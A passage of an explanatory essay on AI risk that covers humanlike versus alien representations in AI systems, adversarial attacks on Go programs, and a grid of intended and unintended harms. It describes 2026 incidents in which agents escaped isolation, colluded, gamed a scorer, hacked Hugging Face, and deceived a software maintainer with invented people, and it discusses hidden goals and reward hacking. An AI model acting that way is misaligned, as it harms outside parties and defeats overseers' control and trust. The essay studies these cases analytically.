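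Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the global score rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86 for the standard version of CKA. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for the local measure stayed near 0.85, but even among close neighbours, distances did not match across networks. They therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on which things are near each other. Two networks might both place violins next to cellos but differ in how close together they place them, or how far they place both from dogs.

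Later papers have tried to clarify the disagreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank the possible criteria for agreement from weakest to strongest. The Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it is shared neighbours, one of the weakest criteria. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Gröger and colleagues' result does not settle how to interpret strong local agreement alongside weak global similarity, and sets out to test relations and distances separately at both scales.

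All of these comparisons are between one network and another, and Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could converge on a distinction that no human has. They also describe the Universal Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the features many networks share are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If correct, it would help to connect similarity between networks with similarity to humans. Without such a connection, the convergence results show that networks are becoming more like each other in one respect, but not how close they are to us. The language models in the test had also learned from human text, so the comparison cannot separate the influence of the world from the influence of people's descriptions of it.

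### Chess and Go

Some game-playing programs learn without any human examples, which helps to show whether humanlike concepts come from copying people or from the task itself. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and concepts that human players use. AlphaZero cannot have copied these concepts from people, so the demands of chess must have been enough to produce them.

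Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge that AlphaZero had and people did not. They first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and estimated how many independent directions of internal activity each set used. In one of the two late layers they later searched, AlphaZero's games used 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games did not.

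To find a particular concept, they used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations. They took a line of play that it preferred and one that it judged inferior, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal space that separated them. In symbols, they chose $v$ to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t,$$

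where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity at step $t$ of the better and the worse line. Minimising the norm favours a direction that involves few units. Nobody had to name the concept in advance, so this method avoids the usual dependence on human labels.

Most of the candidate concepts were not useful because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them too well.

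Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The group's results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse on 2.

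In one chess puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, which brings a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn advance that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, that weakness justified giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players know each of these ideas separately, but combining them in this position was new to the grandmaster.

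The study is a proof of concept with four grandmasters. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another program could learn, and then tested whether people could learn them, so they were unlikely to find one that humans cannot grasp. Even so, world champions failed to foresee good moves that they could later understand. People supervising a capable system could likewise be surprised by plans that they would understand only later.

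Go programs have shown a more troubling difference. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learned by playing against itself. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played so badly that it lost to amateurs. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until the whole ring was lost. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of the time. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

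Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of the games.
- Nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender produced a program that a new attacker still beat in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. This attack worked less well when the defender searched further ahead.
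- Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way, did not remove the weakness either.

The defences made attacks harder, and the results date from 2024. Still, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent something that amateurs easily learn, and they suspect that self-play training is the cause. A person playing at KataGo's level would almost certainly not have this blind spot. KataGo's ordinary results gave no sign of it, and people found it only by training an opponent to look for weaknesses.

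### Who is acting when a chatbot acts

Chatbots, unlike KataGo, talk as if they were somebody. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once told the company's staff it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Claude has no body, so the remark makes more sense as something a human character would say.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this into a general account of assistants. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many different people and fictional characters by predicting what they would say. Later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, the network is like an author, and users are talking to one of its characters. The Assistant's beliefs and aims belong to that character, so ordinary psychology should help predict what it does. Marks and colleagues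 recommend reasoning about AI psychology in human terms and adding good examples of AI characters to the training text.

Their main contrast is the Shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the network is itself an agent, with a psychology that may be alien or inscrutable, and it only plays the Assistant. In an intermediate view, the network is something like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. According to *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, training the Assistant might be most of what developers need to do if the operating-system view is right, but would not be enough if something behind the Assistant is driving its behaviour.

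Everyday conversation is not enough to show which of these views is right, because a competent agent playing a helpful assistant would say what a helpful assistant says unless it had a reason not to. Useful evidence would come from situations in which the views predict different behavior.

Experimenters could have one model play many characters with opposed aims, such as a miser, a philanthropist and a loyal civil servant. The Shoggoth view would gain support if the model steered towards the same outcome in every role and found another route when someone blocked the first. A shared habit of style would not count, because authors have those too. If the model's aims changed completely with the role, that would support the persona selection model.

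Other evidence could come from inside the network. If the network uses the same features to drive the Assistant's choices and to represent characters in stories, altering the features for honesty, for example, should change the Assistant and those characters in the same way. An aim that survived the removal of every feature connected with the Assistant character would suggest that the aim came from something else. In a small precedent, Anthropic reports that researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that score AI answers. Claude was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it inside the network. This test was easier than looking for an unknown agent because the researchers had put the goal there and the features were readable.

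A third source of evidence is how models generalise from training. In emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave badly much more widely, as one would expect if the training had changed how the model represents the Assistant's character.

The bad behaviour known when Carlsmith wrote his essay also fits a human-like character fairly well. AI systems had deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for goals people can recognise, such as being helpful, preventing harm or finishing the task. He knew of no especially worrying case of a system going rogue to pursue a really strange goal, though he warns that this could change fast. He also complains that people worried about alignment often count a model's odd failures as evidence while ignoring the many unfamiliar situations in which it behaves well.

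### More reinforcement learning, and more capable systems

The persona selection model depends on pretraining, which is where the characters come from. Reinforcement learning rewards results, whether or not the method resembles anything a person would do. As developers use more reinforcement learning, the Assistant might become less like a character. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether this will happen, and how anyone would notice if agency emerged that did not belong to a persona.

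Some people already see signs that AI systems are drifting away from human ways of thinking. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published transcripts of models reasoning step by step, as part of work on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims of its own. Parts of the wording are odd. Carlsmith says the transcripts give him a rather creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind", though he considers it an open question how to interpret them. A more ordinary explanation is that if training rewards the final result, the words in between can drift as long as they remain useful, much as a doctor's notes turn into private shorthand. The reasoning behind them might still be familiar. Either way, unreadable reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on it to foresee what a system will do.

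It is harder to establish whether systems become more or less humanlike as they improve. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which suggests that larger models rely more on general meanings and less on particular words. Gröger and colleagues' neighbourhood results also show agreement rising with capability, but this is agreement between networks, not between networks and humans.

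By contrast, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of a grandmaster-level chess network. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, which are responsible for the network's strong play. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. But the study compares layers within a single network, not stronger systems with weaker ones. Later layers have to turn an understanding of the position into a choice of move, so human concepts might be harder to detect there in a weak player as well. A proper test would use the same measure on systems of increasing strength, and would vary the amount of reinforcement learning separately from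 their size.

A superintelligence would have a reason to keep human concepts, because they help any system that has to predict or persuade people. It is less certain that its motives would resemble ours. Carlsmith suspects that the motives of current systems would turn out to be quite strange if we really understood how those systems make decisions, and he finds it plausible that this strangeness will persist or increase in more powerful systems built with similar techniques.

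He adds that we should judge how alien a mind is by comparing what the whole system does with what a person would do, not by how strange its machinery is. Human behaviour also comes from tangled circuits that nobody designed. By that standard, Haiku's way of adding is hardly alien, because it gives the answer a person would. KataGo's blind spot is more alien, though it did not show in thousands of ordinary games.

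AlphaZero is perhaps the closest thing to a preview of reinforcement learning far beyond human ability. It arrived at many human chess concepts without human help and added ideas that world champions had missed. Those ideas were harmless because the rules of chess define winning exactly, and winning was all its developers wanted. Few of the goals people would give a superintelligence can be defined in a way that captures everything they want.

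## Which consequences are intended, and by whom

AlphaZero aimed to win, and its developers wanted it to win. A system that acts outside a game can also produce results that only the system aimed at, that only a person intended, or that neither did. We can sort these results by asking whether any person intended them and whether the system aimed at them.

"Any person" includes the developers, the company that runs the system, its users and a thief who has stolen a copy. A person can intend a result for its own sake or as a means to something else. For a machine, a test that does not depend on whether it has wishes is better. Suppose something blocks the result. If the system looks for another way to get it, it was aiming at that result. If the system carries on as before, the result was probably a side effect. The test is imperfect because a limited system might aim at a result and fail to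 find a second way to get it.

The foundation that set a system to work on curing cancer could get results of all these kinds:

| | The system aimed at it | The system did not aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Some person intended it | A drug that shrinks tumours, or a poison that a thief openly asks for | A poison that someone works out from answers to innocent-looking questions |
| No person intended it | Failed trials that the system hides to get faster approval | A shortage of lab chemicals after the system buys up the supply |

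The drug and the poison share a box because the grid sorts results by who intended them, not by whether they are good. The drug is the benefit the foundation hoped for. The poison is misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI system. The system need not share that person's aim. A system that refuses requests for poison would stop the thief who asks openly, but it might answer a series of questions about lab safety that look harmless unless read together.

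Nobody at the foundation wanted the system to hide failed trials, but the system hid them intentionally to get approval. If an auditor finds one hidden trial, such a system will hide the next one better. People who talk about misalignment usually mean this case, in which a system steers towards something its developers and users do not want. The cause may be reward hacking, if the foundation rewarded approvals, or training may have taught the system some other goal.

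The bottom row can also include good results, such as the arthritis treatment that the foundation's system might find by chance. A developer who tried to prevent every unintended result would lose these too, so it is more sensible to try to prevent unwanted results.

### Harm that nobody aimed at

The shortage of lab chemicals is a side effect. The system was trying to get the chemicals, and its plan would have worked just as well if the supplier had restocked the next day. It may have predicted the shortage and given it no weight. In a blunder, the system fails at what it was trying to do, as when it confuses micrograms with milligrams and recommends a thousand times the right dose. More capable systems should blunder less often, but they won't necessarily have fewer side effects, since they can do more and on a larger scale.

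Harm can also come from many systems acting at once. Suppose every hospital has its own purchasing system, and each detects that a chemical is running low and orders extra. Each order is reasonable, but together they empty the warehouse. Better predictions of shortages would make the problem worse, because the systems would all order sooner.

Governments can get into the same position. Rendall and colleagues write about a race between the United States and China to build AGI. The race can make war more likely even if neither government wants one. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals may disagree about which of them is ahead, and both may think they would win. Each might also fear that the other's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that this fear, even if unfounded, could make a government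 quick to strike in a crisis.

Other harms of this kind could happen slowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people handing over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take those decisions back. This could happen without any single decision being a mistake or any system wanting power. The paper adds that people who delegate decisions have not lost control if they can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

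### Harm inside the system

The victims in these examples are all outside the machine, but in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a possible harm inside it, which he calls *mind crime*. To predict how patients will respond to a drug, the foundation's system might simulate them in so much detail that the simulated patients are conscious. It might simulate billions of patients this way, many of them in pain, and delete them when it has its answer. The foundation would get its drug and might never learn that the simulated patients had suffered.

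Bostrom treats mind crime mainly as a side effect, since the system simulates minds to make predictions, not to make them suffer. But he also considers a system that threatens to mistreat simulated minds in order to blackmail somebody who cares about them. In that case the system would intend the suffering as a means.

This concern depends on whether a simulation can be conscious, which nobody knows. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body will not be worried. Anyone who is unsure has a practical problem, because people usually notice an unintended harm when a victim complains, falls ill or goes missing, and a simulated patient does none of these where people can see it. Telling the system not to hurt anyone may not help unless it counts simulated people as people.

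### How published classifications divide the risks

Other writers divide the subject differently, often because they ask a different question. In "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" (2016), Yampolskiy classifies systems by how and when they became dangerous. The cause may be deliberate human action, a human mistake, the system's environment (such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in its memory), or the system's own development. Each can occur before or after people start using the system, which makes eight pathways. Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the most dangerous, partly because people who build a malicious system can also make all the ordinary mistakes.

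His scheme classifies systems, while the grid classifies results. If a criminal tricks a well-behaved system into giving harmful advice, the advice is plainly misuse, but the system has not become dangerous in any obvious sense. However, the grid does not account for timing, which matters to anyone deciding whether to inspect a system before release or monitor it afterwards.

Policy discussions often use just two categories, accidents and misuse. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in "Thinking About Risks From AI" (2019) that both direct attention to the last step before the harm, whether a person's wrongdoing or a machine's unexpected behavior. They added a third category, *structure*, for the ways in which technology changes the incentives and pressures that people act under. The race between governments belongs in this category. The grid places it among the harms that nobody aimed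 at, next to the thousandfold dose. This is a weakness of the grid, because the two harms need different remedies, an engineer's fix for the dose calculation and a treaty to slow the race.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell built their taxonomy, "TASRA" (2023), around accountability. They ask whose actions led to a harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types. Two are weaponisation by criminals and weaponisation by states. In another, responsibility is spread among so many creators that nobody is accountable. In two more, a system's effect is bigger or worse than its makers expected. The remaining type is *wilful indifference*, where a company sells a product that it knows will do widespread harm as a side effect of making money.

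The grid classifies wilful indifference poorly. It puts harm that the company foresaw but did not intend in the same box as harm it did not foresee, although most people would blame the company for harm it foresaw. Assigning blame therefore requires both the grid and the distinction between intended and foreseen harm made at the start of this report.

The largest collection of such risks is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications. Its scheme builds partly on Yampolskiy's, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. The scheme records whether a human or an AI caused each risk and, separately, whether the risk was intentional. MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it is due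 to an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is due to an unexpected one.

By that definition, an oncologist who prescribes chemotherapy causes hair loss intentionally, because she expects it. A company that sells a product it knows to be harmful also causes the harm intentionally, and the definition may be meant to include such cases. The scheme does distinguish a criminal who attacks a bank from an AI system that attacks one unprompted, since it would list the cause as "human" in the first case and "AI" in the second. But when a criminal directs a willing AI system to attack the bank, both are pursuing the result, and the scheme has to list only one of them as the cause.

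The repository's first version, from 2024, lists 777 risks, of which 35% are intentional and 37% are unintentional. The rest did not fit either label clearly. These figures count how often classifications include each type of risk, so they don't measure how often such harm happens or how bad it would be.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Until recently, most examples of a system aiming at a serious harm that no person wanted were imaginary or came from staged tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and its staff worked at OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

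OpenAI had asked the agents to take a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified weakness, and the instructions made clear that other methods would not count. The test authors estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into that way, which nobody had intended.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them on tasks they could not do. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and METR concludes that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing the answers seems to have been a secondary aim.

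The attack was also unnecessary for this purpose, because the agents already had a way to cheat. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

The agents intended the attack as a means of passing a test, but no person intended it. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They reasoned that the information would be useful to the group, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused. A discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes its reasoning, in which it calls the activity malicious.

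The agents' ultimate goals are less clear. The simplest guess is that each wanted the highest score for itself, but this does not easily explain why some agents risked failing their own task, or deliberately ended their own run, to get information for the others. Many of these agents, however, believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and so had little to lose. Agents also gave each other assignments, and may have treated these as instructions. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If this contributed, a disposition that OpenAI intended helped to cause an unintended attack. METR had no remit to investigate the question.

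Pachocki's observation that the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people needs a small qualification. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents seemed motivated to deceive humans, though only rarely. One agent proposed a malicious change to some code and gave it a misleading description that a human reviewer might have believed. Most of the agents' deception targeted the automatic scorer.

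METR acknowledges limits to its evidence. There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them very long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of the material. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was. OpenAI also chose the dates for the inquiry and could remove confidential details.

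### The British tests

A few weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Two of the actions came from one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

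In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into real public software. It invented several people to pressure the software's volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI says it did so to complete its task. This agent deliberately crossed the boundary that OpenAI's agents had mostly respected, so we can infer little about one company's model from one kind of good behaviour in another's.

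AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It did not tell them to leave real people alone, since this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Merton described this kind of error, in which people assume that what worked before will work again.

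AISI also accidentally made some runs harder, and in those runs the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. This can't fully explain why agents misbehaved, because some did so in other runs even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that thought the volunteer was a character in an exercise would have intended something different from one that knew he was real.

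Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation announced further incidents on the same day. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The name suits AISI's case fairly well, because the instructions did not exclude what the agent did. I think it suits the Hugging Face attack less well. A genie exploits what the wisher forgot to say, but OpenAI's instructions specified which method to use, and the agents worked hard to get around them.

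### From these cases to a superintelligence

The incidents show that a system can aim at a serious real-world harm that no person wanted or asked for, and that it can recognise an action as wrong and still take it. Neither finding depends on the system thinking differently from humans. The agents were trying to pass a test, got stuck, cheated and helped other agents cheat, and human students do most of this too.

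It is harder to say what a much more capable system would do. Part of the trouble came from the agents' limitations. They attacked Hugging Face because they were wrong about the scorer. A more capable system might have realised that its first way of cheating would work, in which case it would not have attacked, and perhaps nobody would have noticed the cheating. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that human vigilance made the difference. A system that lied better might have got its code accepted. Greater capability could therefore remove some of these harms, hide others and make others worse, and we can't tell from these incidents how common each outcome would be.

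The two incidents are also poor evidence of how often such things happen. The testers had switched off safeguards, set hacking tasks and unintentionally made some of those tasks impossible. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Neither report shows that an agent had a lasting goal of its own that it would have carried into other work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a path to catastrophe has several steps, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the rest: something goes wrong, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and society fails to recover. In both incidents something went wrong and the effects reached outsiders, but people then stopped those effects.

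### Where misuse and misalignment meet

In these incidents, it was easy to tell that no one wanted the harm. Pachocki expects this to get harder, and writes that the boundary between misuse and misaligned behaviour "will blur" as AI gains more agency. He thinks a very capable agent trained and instructed to do harm is likely to go further than the person responsible intended. For example, a gang might tell an agent to lock a hospital's billing records and demand a ransom. The agent could also shut down the intensive care unit to make the hospital more likely to pay, causing deaths that no person intended.

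A single incident can therefore have results in two boxes, so the grid sorts results rather than incidents. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in other ways, suggests how this could happen. Criminals who train a model to steal may also, without intending to, make it more likely to kill.

An AI system can also get people to intend a harm. Pachocki predicts that some agents will pursue their own objectives and find ways to work with people by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them. If an AI system bribes a technician to switch off an alarm, the technician intends to switch it off. Applied strictly, the grid counts the result as intended by a person, though he would never have thought of it without the system. To understand this case, we need to ask who started it as well as who intended it.

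Vague orders cause a similar difficulty. A manager might tell a system to win a contract by any means and deliberately not ask how. If the system bribes an official, the manager can truthfully say he never intended a bribe. This is close to wilful indifference, which courts have long dealt with in cases involving human subordinates. A very capable system could make the excuse more tempting, because it can do the whole job without anyone else in the office knowing.

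### Whether obedience makes misuse easier

It may also be hard to reduce misuse and misalignment at the same time. A system that does whatever its operators want won't pursue unwanted goals of its own, but it will be an excellent tool for an operator who wants something terrible. Friederich and Yum made this argument in separate earlier papers, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) develop it in *Misalignment or misuse?*, where they use "AGI" to mean something close to a superintelligence.

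One argument starts from a narrow definition, in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned superintelligent system might take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. Whoever controlled an aligned one would have more power than any technology gives anyone today, and could take over instead. Misuse seems to require some alignment, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out his plans with a system that ignores him.

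A simple model, which is not in their paper, shows what follows and what doesn't. Let $a$ be the probability that the system does what its operators want, and $m$ the probability of catastrophe if it does not. Suppose that $n$ people have access, and that each independently has a probability $p$ of using an obedient system to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then

$$R = (1-a)\,m + a\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

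Making the system more obedient raises $a$, which always increases the second term, the risk from misuse. But it lowers the total as long as $m$ is greater than the expression in square brackets, so there can be a trade-off even when obedience makes people safer overall. The risk from misuse also grows quickly with the number of people who have access. If each independently has a 1% chance of misusing the system, the probability that at least one will is 1% for one person and 63% for a hundred. Restricting access to a few people reduces this probability but leaves those few with enormous power over everyone else.

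One way to avoid this problem is to deny that a misaligned system would be so dangerous. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme amounts of power are not generally more useful for a goal than moderate amounts, and that seizing power has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people. Another objection is that such a system might not pursue any consistent goal, and might instead act on habits that different situations trigger. They answer that it would still need to plan, and that habits can include seeking power. They claim only that the danger is credible, and say that settling the question would take extensive empirical evidence. In the model, someone who accepts these objections would choose a low value of $m$, and would then have more reason to worry about obedience.

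Others might object to the narrow definition of alignment. A system with good values would refuse to help a dictator, so it could be safe from both misuse and misalignment. This is close to what Pachocki means by value alignment, as opposed to goal alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that alignment need not increase misuse in principle, so they describe a trade-off that depends on circumstances rather than an inescapable dilemma. But they argue that many current techniques plausibly do increase it. A developer who can train a system to refuse criminals can usually also train it to obey the developer. A system that refuses orders on principle will also refuse good orders if its principles are slightly wrong, and its operators may then find it hard to correct.

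Pachocki thinks that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other people's AI, for example by securing computer networks. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness. A more obedient system could reduce the harm from misuse if aligned systems help defenders more than attackers, but nobody has shown that they will.

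Some precautions may avoid the trade-off because they do not depend on what the system or its user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend techniques that limit the damage a misaligned system can do, protection against tricks that get around a system's training, and above all good governance. Another example is the filters that developers put on their models to stop people from using them for hacking. OpenAI had switched these filters off for the test, and METR thinks it likely that they would have blocked many of the agents' actions in the 2026 Hugging Face attack, even though no person was misusing the models. However, a superintelligence might find a way past such a filter, and whoever controls the filter can turn it off.

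## Why a stated goal leaves out what was meant

A perfectly obedient system could still do harm nobody wants, because people never state everything they want. In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and he starves because his food turns to gold too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the wish as an incomplete representation of his desires. He wanted gold, but he also wanted to eat, and he had never before needed to say so.

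Contracts between people are incomplete as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention several reasons economists have found, such as mistakes, the effort of drafting and the difficulty of enforcing some terms. Usually this does little harm, because custom and law fill the gaps, as they could not for Midas's wish. A builder who agrees to renovate a kitchen knows not to start at three in the morning, and if he does, the customer can appeal to custom and probably to the law.

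### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom calls the machine version of this problem *perverse instantiation*. An AI satisfies the stated criteria of its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, in a way that violates what its programmers intended. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) goes through his best-known example. Programmers tell a superintelligence to make people smile, imagining that it will tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin because that is more efficient. If the programmers had told it not to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could have stimulated the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they had asked it to make people happy instead, it could have put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and left them on.

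Each correction blocks one method, and programmers can only block methods they think of. People trying to make someone smile don't consider paralysis, so they don't notice that their instruction allows it. A system without human habits of thought might consider it along with every other method. Bostrom expects similar trouble when a programmer's goal is to promote justice, freedom or democracy.

In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner objects that the definition is too broad. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Its programmers wanted it to win, but they can't have intended a move they had never thought of. If every unintended method is perverse, then Move 37 was too, even though finding such methods is much of the reason for using AI. Wolf-Brenner also thinks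 it unfair to blame the machine for a vague request. A vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning his diet can't complain that the cook violated his intentions by serving ham.

Move 37 was unforeseen but not unwanted. AlphaGo's programmers would have welcomed the move if somebody had shown it to them in advance, whereas Bostrom's programmers would have rejected the paralysis. Perverse instantiation is a worry about what happens to people, regardless of who is at fault, so the sandwich example still applies even though the cook may well be blameless, because the vegetarian is left without lunch.

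Weak systems also meet stated goals in ways their designers did not intend. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A better specification would add that the top face must be above the bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to forget one of these conditions, even for a task a toddler can do.

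*AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that omissions from a stated goal become dangerous as a system gains power. Today's spam filters can only block messages, but a very powerful one could also reduce spam by killing the spammers or shutting down the internet, and might do so knowing that nobody had meant that.

### What happens to the things a goal omits

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Russell (2014) gives a more general reason to expect trouble than these examples do, one that doesn't depend on a storyteller choosing the worst method. He says that if the state of the world depends on $n$ variables and a system's objective mentions only $k$ of them, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be terrible for them.

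Suppose a city has 100 doctors, of whom $x$ treat cancer and $y$ do everything else, so that $x + y = 100$. The city's residents want both kinds of care. For simplicity, let the value of an arrangement to them be $xy$, which is zero if either kind is missing. A system that assigns the doctors has the goal of making $x$ as large as possible.

| Cancer doctors ($x$) | Other doctors ($y$) | Value to the city ($xy$) |
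|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first the system does a lot of good. After it has moved 30 doctors, the city has the best possible arrangement. After 60, the city is no better off than it was at the start, and after 80, nobody is left to set a broken leg. The system empties the other wards because every doctor there could be treating cancer instead, not out of hostility to the other patients.

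This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." While the city had too few cancer doctors, their number was a fair guide to how well the city was doing. Once the system aimed at the number itself, it kept adding doctors after the number had stopped being a useful guide.

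Russell's claim is about what often happens, and two critics have asked how often. According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the claim is likely to be true if a system pushes some variable to an unusual maximum or minimum, but this is less obvious if the variable only needs a plausible value. A system told to assign at least 40 doctors to cancer could stop at 40, leaving 60 for everything else and giving the city a value of 2,400.

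*AGI is likely to be cautious* makes a different objection, that a system is likely to push omitted variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. This is partly right. A system that suspected that cancer patients sometimes needed the emergency department would hesitate before closing it. But it would be protecting the department for the sake of $x$, and it would have less reason for caution as it learned exactly which doctors its cancer patients needed. I expect a superintelligence to learn this quite quickly.

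### When leaving anything out is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a formal version of Russell's remark. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the goal they give a machine includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but all of them use up the same limited resource, as the two kinds of care use up doctors.

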